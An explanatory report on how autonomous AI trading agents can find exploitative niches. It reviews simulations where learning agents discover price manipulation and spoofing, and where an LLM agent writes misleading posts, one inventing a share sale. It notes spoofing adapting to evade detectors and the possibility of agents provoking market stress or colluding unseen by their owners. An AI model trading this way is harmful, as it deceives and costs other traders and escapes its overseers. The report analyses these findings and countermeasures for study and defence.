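# Exploitative niches among autonomous AI agents in shared markets

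## Markets, learning agents and exploitative niches

Autonomous trading agents are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell and place the orders themselves. Their owners usually judge them by profit, and some of the programs adjust their behaviour according to what has made money before. Traders often make money in ways that help the market, such as standing ready to trade when others want to or pushing a wrong price towards the right one. But some strategies make money by damaging the market, and a program that searches by trial and error for whatever is profitable may find those too. Programs in the same market can also copy one another, coordinate, or crowd into the same positions, which can do more damage than any one of them could alone.

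### How an order becomes a price

Most large exchanges run on an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. Suppose a share is worth about 100 and the book looks like this:

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 98 | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| 96 | 100 | 104 | 100 |

The gap between the best offer to buy (99) and the best offer to sell (101) is the spread, and the midpoint, 100, is what people loosely call the price. Someone who wants 50 shares immediately pays 101 each. Someone who wants 250 has to take all 100 shares at 101, all 100 at 102 and another 50 at 104, which costs 25,500, or an average of 102 a share. The cheapest remaining offer is now 104, so the midpoint has moved from 100 to 101.50, and this movement is the order's price impact. If 1,000 shares had been waiting at 101, the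 same order would have cost 101 a share and left the midpoint unchanged. A market is liquid when people can trade a lot quickly without moving the price much.

Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at 99 and sells at 101 earns 2. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which trade by algorithm at very high speed, had taken over this business on most venues.

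A market maker risks trading with someone who knows more than it does. Suppose it sells a share at 101. If the buyer has no special information, the share is worth 100 on average and the sale earns 1. If the buyer knows that the share is worth 104, the sale loses 3. The market maker therefore breaks even when one buyer in four is informed. Above that fraction it has to widen the spread or stop quoting, and then everyone pays, including a pension fund with no special information. In the classic models that Aldridge surveys, the spread compensates the market maker for this risk. A strategy aimed at market makers therefore also costs people who never traded with the strategist, because they pay the wider spread.

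### Fixed rules, learned rules and language models

A fixed trading algorithm follows a strategy written by a person. A common example splits a large order into small pieces and releases them through the day in proportion to other traders' volume, to keep price impact low. Such a program can be very fast and do a great deal of harm, but its strategy changes only when a programmer edits it.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The designer decides what the agent can observe, which actions it can take and what counts as reward, which in trading is usually profit. The agent then works out the strategy by trial and error, and actions that bring higher reward become more likely. Q-learning is one of the simplest versions. The agent keeps a number, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking that action in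 that situation and choosing well afterwards. After each action the agent corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best action available there. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, which is the action's new estimated value minus its old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward, so an agent with γ = 0 considers only the present trade.

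Suppose a market-making agent in a calm market posts a narrow spread, an action it currently values at 2. The action earns 4, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's new estimate for the narrow spread is 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 2.47, so it will favour narrow spreads a little more.

An agent that always took the highest-valued action could get stuck on the first thing that worked. Designers therefore add exploration, which means the agent acts at random on some steps, perhaps one in twenty. Exploration can lead it to strategies, good or bad, that its designer never thought of. The learning rule contains no term for other people's losses unless someone builds one into r. In a market, the next situation depends partly on how other traders respond, so an agent will come to value actions that provoke a useful response,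 whatever the reason for that response.

LLM agents make decisions using a large language model that was trained on a great deal of text about markets, and their owners instruct them in ordinary language. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design as a loop in which the agent takes in prices, news and charts, retrieves notes on earlier trades, reasons in words about what to do, issues an order and records the outcome. Such an agent can change its strategy without any change to the underlying model, because its stored notes change what the model reads next time. Developers can also train the model itself with reinforcement learning, so LLM agents overlap with reinforcement-learning agents.

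Of the 185 studies in the survey of research on LLM traders, 80 had a system issue trading actions and measured the results in historical data, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. A strategy that trades often can look profitable if the results leave out the spread, so these studies are more reliable on how people build the agents than on how much the agents earn.

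### Profit that corrects a price and profit that falsifies one

In this report, an exploitative niche is a repeatable source of profit that leaves the market as a whole worse off, for example through false prices, lost liquidity or instability. The field has no standard definition. A losing counterparty is not enough to make a strategy exploitative, because someone loses on many healthy trades. A lawful strategy can still be exploitative if it drains liquidity from the market.

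A learning agent rewarded only for profit would receive the same reward for correcting a price as for manipulating one, if the profit were the same. For example, one trader makes 2 a share by buying at 98 when the shares are worth 100. The people who sold to her did worse than they might have, but her buying pushes the price towards 100, so everyone who trades afterwards does so at a more accurate price. Another trader also makes 2 a share, but by spoofing. He already owns shares worth 100 and places large buy orders that he intends to cancel. Others mistake these orders for real demand, and the price rises to 102. He sells at 102 and cancels the orders, and the price falls back. The people who bought from him have paid 102 for shares worth 100.

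Real cases are harder to judge, partly because nobody can look up what a share is worth. One example is sniping, in which a fast trader picks off quotes that are out of date. Suppose news lifts the value of a share from 100 to 103, and a market maker's offer at 101 stands for a few more microseconds. The first trader to reach the offer buys at 101. Like the earlier trader's purchase at 98, this moves the price in the right direction. But the market maker was about to move the quote anyway, so the correction came only microseconds sooner, and the loss gives every market maker a reason to quote a wider spread. Aldridge, following work by Eric Budish and colleagues, compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm must pay for speed because its rivals do, and ordinary investors end up bearing the cost. But the same survey also cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads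 and that high-frequency traders tended to trade against temporary pricing errors. Whether sniping counts as an exploitative niche therefore depends on how the benefit of slightly faster prices compares with the harm of somewhat more expensive trading, which may differ between markets.

Intent is the other difficulty. Honest market makers constantly cancel orders because prices move and make their old quotes unsafe. A cancelled order is a spoof if the trader never meant it to trade. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, describes a hypothetical case in which two firms independently use reinforcement-learning agents as market makers in corporate bonds. One agent, trained only to get good executions, might find that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them helps its real orders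 to trade. No person planned this, and it is hard to say what an "intention to cancel" would be in a program that stores value estimates.

The same case can also cause harm without any trickery. If both agents respond to the same signal by pulling their quotes, each avoids a loss, but together they remove liquidity that other traders were counting on. FMSB holds that these risks are the same kind as those of any highly automated strategy. That seems right about the type of harm, but it is less reassuring about detection. Investigators usually find out what a fixed algorithm was for by asking the person who wrote the rule, which may not be possible when an agent has learned its own strategy.

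### The Bank of England's concern

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what advanced trading models might do if they acted with more autonomy than they had at the time. Such models might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. They "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make those events more likely. The committee added that the models could collude or otherwise manipulate markets without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

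Some traders can profit from a crisis because others are forced to trade. When asset prices fall, a fund that borrowed to buy those assets may have to sell them at whatever price it can get, and anyone who has cash and doesn't have to sell can buy them cheaply. Market makers who keep quoting can charge wider spreads.

The Q-learning rule shows how an agent that profits from market stress could learn to cause it. In an invented example, an agent values being in a calm market at 10 and in a stressed one at 30. Selling heavily would lose it 5 now but raise the chance of stress in the next period from 1% to 40%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30), or about 9.2, while selling is worth −5 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30), or 11.2, so the agent sells. It only needs a record that heavy selling tends to lead to profitable conditions, not a concept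 of a crisis or a wish to cause one.

Several conditions must hold before a trading agent could learn to profit by making market stress more likely. The agent must trade on a large enough scale to change the odds of stress, and it must have met stress often enough, in live trading or simulation, to have learned how profitable it is. It must also get past its firm's limits on order size and losses. The Bank of England described obstacles that trading firms had reported: good data are scarce in many markets, and neural networks behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training. A model trading without constraints could well ruin its owner before it reached that point. The committee also thought AI might make markets more resilient, for instance by helping leveraged firms manage risk and avoid forced sales. It presented the stress-seeking model as a scenario and cited no actual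 case.

### Who lets agents place orders

Broad surveys of AI in finance are of limited help here, because most of the uses they count do not involve markets. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance opened a worldwide survey in late 2025, announced in *Global survey explores AI’s future in financial services* (2025), and published the results in April 2026 in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the financial firms that responded, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps on their own; 29% were running pilots and 23% were further along. The most common uses of AI of any kind were internal, led by process automation at 79%. For "trading and portfolio intelligence", the figures were 40% of fintech companies and 42% of traditional institutions, also covering any kind of AI and including pilots. That category includes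 both tools that summarise research and tools that send orders, so the figures give at most a loose upper bound on the share of firms using AI to send orders.

FMSB's review, drawn from discussions with its members, is more useful because it separates AI's functions. Some AI is a support tool, such as one that turns a client's chat message into a trade ticket. The most common use in trading is as an input, such as a price forecast that feeds a conventional execution algorithm. In a smaller group of systems, AI takes part in the decision itself, choosing a venue or splitting an order. FMSB reported that no market-facing AI in wholesale markets was fully autonomous, and that firms were not understood to be using generative AI directly in trading.

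FMSB uses "full autonomy" to mean operation without human supervision or the possibility of intervention. A system can fall short of this without a person approving each order, and many firms already automate most of their trading decisions. In another of FMSB's illustrative cases, reinforcement learning adjusts client prices and the execution of orders, within fixed limits on price, size and position that are separate from the AI. A learning component can therefore influence live orders in a system that is not fully autonomous.

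Later reports from the professional side are consistent with this, although they are not all independent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cited the FMSB review in *Agents of change* (June 2026) when she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. In *FILS US 2026*, Barnes (2026) heard from people preparing for an industry conference in Boston that live use in core trading remained limited, but suspected that the panels would show the more conservative end of what firms were building. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported that professional traders still held that view in late November and gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason.

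In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced accounts in which a customer's AI agent can trade shares, with access only to money the customer has deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). In June the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a user's account within limits the user sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reported the launch and a warning from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, that such agents can act beyond their authority.

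At the end of September, Robinhood began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user could tell the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions held. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time. They can also choose whether to approve each trade, so the agent can place orders without approval.

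How much these agents trade is unclear. More than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts through the earlier, more technical version, and Roberts reported agents "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, far more than people need to rebalance their savings, so the figure may well include requests for prices and other data as well as completed trades.

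## How one learning agent discovers manipulation

A learning agent can find a manipulative strategy only if one is profitable in its market. In some markets manipulation is profitable because traders believe false rumours or fake orders, and in others simply because of how the price responds to ordinary purchases and sales. The second case is the easiest to work through.

### A profit hidden in price impact

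Suppose that every trade of v shares permanently moves the price by √v, up for a purchase and down for a sale, and that the trader pays or receives the price halfway through the move. The price starts at 100, and a trader buys four shares one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by 1, so it ends at 104 and she pays 100.50 + 101.50 + 102.50 + 103.50 = 408. She then sells all four in a single order. Since √4 is 2, the price falls only to 102, and she receives 4 × 103 = 412. She has made 4 and holds no shares, and the price is 2 higher than when she started, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

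If impact were linear, at 1 per share, the four-share sale would push the price from 104 back to 100. She would receive 4 × 102 = 408, exactly what she paid.

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, turned this into a general result. They define price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit, where a round trip is a series of trades that ends with the same holding it began with. If permanent impact stays the same over time and a trader can trade often enough, only linear permanent impact rules out such manipulation. Temporary impact, which affects only the trader's own price, can take other shapes. Gatheral (2008), in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, reached the same conclusion for continuous trading, starting from the principle that no round trip makes money on average, which he called "no dynamic arbitrage".

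A commission on each share doesn't eliminate the opportunity to profit from manipulation. In the example, a commission of 1 per share on eight shares turns the profit of 4 into a loss of 4. But buying 16 shares one at a time and selling them all at once earns 96 before costs, and the commission is only 32, which leaves a profit of 64.

Linear price impact doesn't prevent manipulation either if liquidity changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a trader buys one share at 11 and another at 12 in a thin market, where each purchase raises the price by 1. She later sells both at 12, when the market is deep enough that her sales don't move the price, and makes a profit of 1.

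It is much less clear that real markets offer such profits. Researchers find that large trades move prices less per share than small ones, but part of the movement fades. Gatheral showed that if impact grows with trading speed as v^δ and decays with time as 1/t^γ, then δ and γ must add up to at least 1 to prevent manipulation. He cites estimates of about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for γ, which put real markets at the boundary, but he left out the spread and other frictions, which make manipulation harder. *Feedback and efficiency in limit order markets* (2007) tested for a related kind of arbitrage on the Paris exchange and found none in any stock it examined. That result depended on the spread and on how both sides of the order book reacted.

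The square-root rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. It describes the impact of a whole large order that a trader executes in pieces, and Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, built a model of the order book that reproduces the rule and is provably free of price manipulation. The example shows how both can hold. If the four small purchases count as one order and together lift the price by √4, they cost about 405.15, the sale brings in 404, and the trader loses money. The round trip is profitable only if the market treats each small purchase as unrelated to the one before, and market makers have good reason not to do that. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, also disputed the claim that permanent impact has to be linear.

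### An agent that searches for the round trip

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) put a learning agent into a simulated market that they knew contained a profitable round trip. The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a relative of Q-learning that can choose any quantity rather than one from a short list. One neural network, the actor, takes in the situation and outputs a trade size. A second, the critic, estimates the trade's value, as Q(s, a) does. Training corrects the critic's estimates and adjusts the actor to choose sizes with higher estimated values.

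Each run lasted 21 steps, and the agent had to begin and end with no shares. It could see its holding, the time and the price. An order for v shares moved the price permanently by 0.0001 × v^0.1 and cost a further 0.0003 × v per share. The price also changed randomly. Because the exponent was only 0.1, an order for 15 shares, the largest allowed, permanently moved the price only 1.3 times as far as an order for one.

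After 500 training runs, the agent had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last. The researchers compared it with two optimisers that knew the market's formula, one that also knew all the parameters and one that had to estimate them from simulated orders. The table gives average profit per test run, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

| Volatility | Full knowledge | Parameters estimated from 500 orders | Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | DDPG agent, 500 training runs |
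|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.003 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |

At the two lower levels of volatility, the agent made a statistically significant profit, about a fifth of what the optimiser with full knowledge earned. At the highest level, neither the agent's profit nor the optimiser's was distinguishable from zero. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) found something similar in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, in a setting unrelated to manipulation. Their AI traders learned the right kind of response to price impact, but the response could be too small.

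The comparison using estimated parameters is more worrying. Given 500 orders to learn from, the optimiser lost heavily despite having the correct formula, presumably because it traded too much on bad estimates. The agent, which had no formula and trained on the same number of runs, made money. With ten times the data and calm prices, the optimiser outperformed the agent. An agent could therefore exploit a weakness in a market before anyone, including its owner, has a good enough model to reveal it.

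The highest volatility, the only one based on real data, was too high for a single step. The researchers calculated it from 2018 data on Microsoft shares for a whole order lasting about 0.39 of a day, then applied it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it comes to about 0.0037, close to the middle row of the table, so the agent's result at the highest volatility doesn't show that it would fail under realistic conditions. The exponent of 0.1 differs more from real markets, for which Gatheral cites an estimate of about 0.6. The best manipulative strategy takes a smaller position as the exponent gets closer to 1.

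How much the agent discovered is also debatable. The reward formula in the paper credits the agent with the share price whenever it buys, although buying costs money, so the agent had a reason to buy at every step. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold for 20 steps instead. The rule against ending with shares also forced the last trade. The main thing left to learn was the size of the trades, and the agent did this well. By the paper's formula, a trader who buys at a steady rate for 20 steps and sells everything in the last step can expect to make at most about 5 in the table's units, which is what the agent made. Spreading the sale over the last three steps would roughly double that, but the agent didn't find this strategy.

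### An agent that learns to spoof

Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a market with ten high-frequency traders that read the book and predicted the next price move from the waiting orders. Another 1,000 traders ignored the book and traded on private estimates of the share's value.

Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid, waited for others to push the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. The spoofer made money under a wide range of settings, so Byrd knew the market could be spoofed before any agent started learning.

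A Q-learning agent then replaced the spoofer. Its input was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, sell its holding, cancel its open orders, replace its bid or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, less a small fee for every message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing.

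The Q-learning rule shows how such an agent could learn the full spoofing sequence one estimate at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it holds shares it could sell for a gain of 100, and that it places a large bid while exploring. The order-book traders take the bid for real demand and raise their own, so the agent now sells for a gain of 300. That raises its estimate for selling in this situation. With γ = 0.9, its estimate for placing a bid while holding shares then climbs towards 0.9 × 300 = 270, above the 100 from selling at once. After the sale, a leftover bid may fill just as the price drops back, so its estimate for cancelling the bid also rises.

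After ten simulated days of training, Byrd's agent behaved much like the hand-written spoofer and, for most order sizes, earned more. With bids of 1,500 shares it averaged about $121,000 a day, while a version that could only buy, sell or wait averaged $405.

With bids of 2,500 shares, the agent made about $62,000 a day, while the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million. Profits in this market sum to zero, so more than 99% of that money went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. The order-book traders may have lost it by trading at false prices, which benefited whoever was on the other side. This is likelier than Byrd's suggestion that they had previously been exploiting the others, because most of the order-book traders were already losing money when nobody was spoofing.

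The agent worked out the order of the moves by itself, but the moves were ready-made, and the market included ten traders who reliably fell for them. *The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 review of AI risks in finance, concludes from this and similar work that spoofing by agents "arises often". Its evidence supports the narrower claim that spoofing arises readily in simulators where agents can place and cancel orders and other traders trust the order book.

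### Changing the reward

If profit leads an agent to manipulation, the obvious remedy is to make manipulation less profitable. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) tried this in *Learning Unfair Trading*, using a very small model. A trader moves across a grid towards a target portfolio. A blocked square represents poor liquidity, and a manipulative order can move the block. From one square, the trader can reach the target in two moves by manipulating the market or in four by trading honestly.

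When both kinds of order cost 1, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. Raising the cost of a manipulative order to 4.53 made honest trading the best action in every square. Manipulation persisted even when it worked only half or a tenth of the time, partly because an attempt cost no more than an honest order.

The researchers included spoofing among the available actions and computed the best strategy with everything known, so the model shows when spoofing is profitable but not how an agent would discover it. The model also assumes that every offence is fined. If a regulator caught only one offence in ten, the extra fine of 3.53 would have to be 35.3 to have the same average effect.

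Byrd changed the agent's reward during training instead. A neural network learned to recognise the hand-written spoofer from sequences of 20 actions. On roughly 520,000 sequences it had not seen before, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. It gave the agent's recent behaviour a score between 0 and 1, and the reward for a profitable sale became:

new reward = profit × (1 − score)

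A gain of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counted as $100. In a second version, the reward stayed the same, but the agent became less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

| Agent | Average spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss of a typical order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| All actions, no deterrent | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
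| Reward reduced by score | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Choice of action steered by score | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The deterrent cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit and cut the order-book traders' losses by almost 90%. Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof. That is hard to accept in full, because the last column shows that the order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did beside the agent that couldn't spoof, and the deterred agent earned about 50 times as much as that agent. The deterred agent may have found a way to mislead the traders that didn't resemble the one spoofer the recogniser was trained on. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

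However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing adapted to evade successively better detectors but lost some of its effect as it did so. The report compares this to spam that gets through a filter only by misspelling its message. A recogniser in the reward probably also reduces the damage without ending it.

### An agent that also writes posts

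An agent with a language model can try to move a stock's price by posting about it. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading agent two controls. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a social media post about the stock in that mood. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, classified their sentiment and traded accordingly. The agent's reward depended only on the value of its portfolio, and the agent had no information about what the mood control did.

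The rest of the market was a replay of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days. The agent made an average of $533 a day without the posts and $803 with them, 50% more, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to influence the other trader through its posts.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The other trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to about $20, which accounts for roughly 1% of the agent's extra $270. The rest came either from the replayed orders or from luck. Results varied by thousands of dollars between trials. If the trials were independent, the improvement is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The paper reports no significance test. The agent was also tested on the same hour of data it had trained on. In an earlier test without the second trader, its average profit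 fell to about $20 on data it had not seen.

The posts were a problem whether or not they moved prices. One described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened and accused other traders of running a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which someone talks up a share and then sells it.

### Real costs and traders who adapt

All of these markets are easier to manipulate than a real one. The DDPG agent paid no bid-ask spread, and the agent that wrote posts paid no fixed trading costs. The victims also never learned. Byrd's order-book traders each lost $750,000 a day and kept trading the same way, whereas a real firm would have switched the strategy off. The replayed Nasdaq orders could not react. Byrd proposes replacing the trader that reads posts with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before the new trader ignores the posts.

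Adaptation would remove much of the profit, but it would also make prices respond more slowly to real demand. Traders who stop trusting the order book because some orders are fake would stop learning from honest orders too.

Trading costs also deter manipulation less when the profit lies outside the market. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. The manipulator's trading account alone would have shown a loss, but its gain on the benchmark more than made up for this, probably at the expense of whoever held the opposite stake.

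Costs and experience have not driven human spoofers out of real markets either. Byrd notes that the US derivatives regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one settled for $920 million. These cases show that the opportunity exists outside simulators, but they involved people who meant to deceive. Whether the law covers an agent that spoofs by accident is a separate question about intent.

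A learning agent would struggle to find that opportunity by experimenting with real money. Byrd's undeterred agent had occasional catastrophic losses, probably when other traders filled bids that it needed to cancel. Few firms would let a program keep exploring after such a loss, and they would be more likely to train it in a simulator first. The assumptions that make these experiments poor evidence about real markets would then matter in practice, because an agent trained against gullible simulated traders could enter a live market already able to spoof.

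## Profits that come from a market's own rules

Some niches are profitable because of the way a market processes orders or calculates payments. Anyone who understands the procedure can exploit it repeatedly. Unlike spoofing, these niches don't depend on other traders misreading the order book, so traders can't close them by becoming more sceptical. Share trading, blockchains and electricity markets each have a well-documented example, and in each market people have tried to close the niche by changing the rules.

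### One latency race

An exchange with a continuous order book processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. This allows latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by reacting to it slightly sooner than everyone else. Traders usually do this by sniping out-of-date quotes, and the simplest case is a share that trades on two exchanges.

Suppose a share trades at about £100 on exchanges A and B, and a market maker on B is offering one for £100.01. A large purchase on A lifts the price there to £100.10. Five equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the change at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while the other four send orders to buy. Exchange B has to process one of the five messages first. Four times out of five it will be an order to buy, and the buyer gets a share worth £100.10 for 9p less.

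Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that competition only changes who wins this profit, rather than shrinking it as competition normally would. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Between price jumps, nine ordinary investors each trade one share with the market maker, at a price 1p worse than the share's value. The market maker earns 9p from them, loses 9p to a sniper four times out of five, and keeps 1.8p on average. Each sniper wins 9p one time in five, which also averages 1.8p.

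No firm has a reason to undercut this spread. A market maker that charged investors only 0.5p would collect 4.5p and lose an average of 7.6p to snipers, so it would earn more as a sniper. New competitors don't lower the charge either. With ten fast firms, market making and sniping are still equally profitable at a charge of 1p, and investors still pay 9p per jump, of which each firm gets 0.9p. If every firm becomes twice as fast, one of them still comes first, so firms keep spending on speed until the spending has used up the profit.

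### What the races cost

Ordinary market data record only the winners of a race, because an order that arrives too late never changes the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones, covering the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote at almost the same instant, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

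A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average prize was only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winning trade was losing money one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, which means much of the money went from other market participants to a few very fast firms.

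Race profits were 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside races. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so the researchers calculated that trading would be about 17% cheaper without races. They estimated yearly race profits at £60 million for UK shares and about $5 billion (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) for shares worldwide.

The London figures are strong evidence because the failed messages record the races directly. The worldwide figure is much less certain. It extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to every other stock market, and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. Its range reflects different definitions of a race rather than differences between countries. Aquilina and colleagues thought the cost was too small for households to worry about in their savings, but that large investors would notice it.

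### Auctions in place of a queue

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at the single price that best matches buyers with sellers. If too many people wanted to trade at that price, they would share the available quantity, regardless of who arrived first.

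In the example with two exchanges, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A firm 10 microseconds slower than its rivals would cancel too late only if the price jumped in the last 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even a market maker that failed to cancel would lose little, because the four snipers would have to outbid one another for the share, which would push the auction price towards £100.10.

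The best evidence from a real market comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange ran on batch auctions until March 2020, held every five seconds by the end. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) covers 2010 to 2014, when the exchange cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and finds that the market improved overall.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied Taiwan's switch to a continuous order book by comparing its 100 largest shares with similar ones in South Korea. Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profit, fell by 10.9%. Trading became 5.1% more expensive overall, and prices were not clearly more accurate. In the less actively traded of these shares, the two changes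 cancelled out.

The switch came just as the pandemic reached world markets, so the researchers needed the Korean comparison and left February, March and April out of their main results. Their adjusted figures also don't quite fit together. Losses to faster traders rose by about 1.7 basis points and the rest of the spread fell by about 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. The unadjusted averages, however, show total cost rising by about 1.1 basis points. There is therefore stronger evidence that losses to faster traders increased than that trading became more expensive.

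Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) concluded the opposite, that continuous trading brings narrower spreads, more volume and steadier prices. The firm is a market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading, but its position has some independent support. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which liquidity and price accuracy improved after the switch for small and medium-sized companies, though individual investors in the smaller shares lost more. Both studies could be right, because auctions probably help most in busy shares, where races are common, and least in quiet ones, where the main difficulty is finding someone to trade with.

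The main objection to auctions is that no trade can happen between them, so news takes longer to reach prices. In Aldridge's model, continuous exchanges serve traders better than auctions, partly because urgent traders have to wait for half an interval on average. Dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, do best. Aldridge is affiliated with a company that is developing a dark pool. How much the wait matters depends heavily on the length of the interval. Taiwan's five-second interval means an average wait of 2.5 seconds, which is a long time for a market maker with shares to sell, while the 0.05-second average wait from a tenth-of-a-second interval would hardly matter to a pension fund.

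Europe has shorter auctions, but they run beside continuous markets. Aldridge cites a review by the European securities regulator, which found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions used a reference price set elsewhere. The European auctions therefore don't show how well auctions would work as the main market.

### Speed bumps and the exchanges' own interest

A speed bump keeps the continuous order book but delays some messages. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. An equal delay doesn't change anyone's place in the queue, but it gives the exchange time to update orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market. Other designs delay orders that would trade immediately but not cancellations, so the market maker in the earlier example would win every race.

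A market maker could also use that head start to withdraw a quote when a genuine investor's order was on the way, which would make displayed quotes less dependable. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019 and find no broad agreement among regulators on what to do about high-frequency trading. Mandatory delays for AI agents would use the same device, but to leave time for checks or for a person to intervene.

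Exchanges have little reason to end the race themselves. In *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) noted that all 13 US stock exchanges used the continuous design, and argued that exchanges earn money from the race that they would lose under a better design. They recommended that regulators give exchanges a limited push rather than impose a redesign. Exchanges also charge by volume, and in Taiwan trading volume rose after the switch to continuous trading. When Indriawan and colleagues wrote, only one US exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions, and it planned to keep its continuous order book open alongside them.

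### A sandwich on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a new block of transactions joins the record every 12 seconds. A transaction waits in a public list until someone puts it into a block, unless its sender routes it privately. Whoever assembles the block decides the sequence of its transactions. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing, inserting or reordering transactions.

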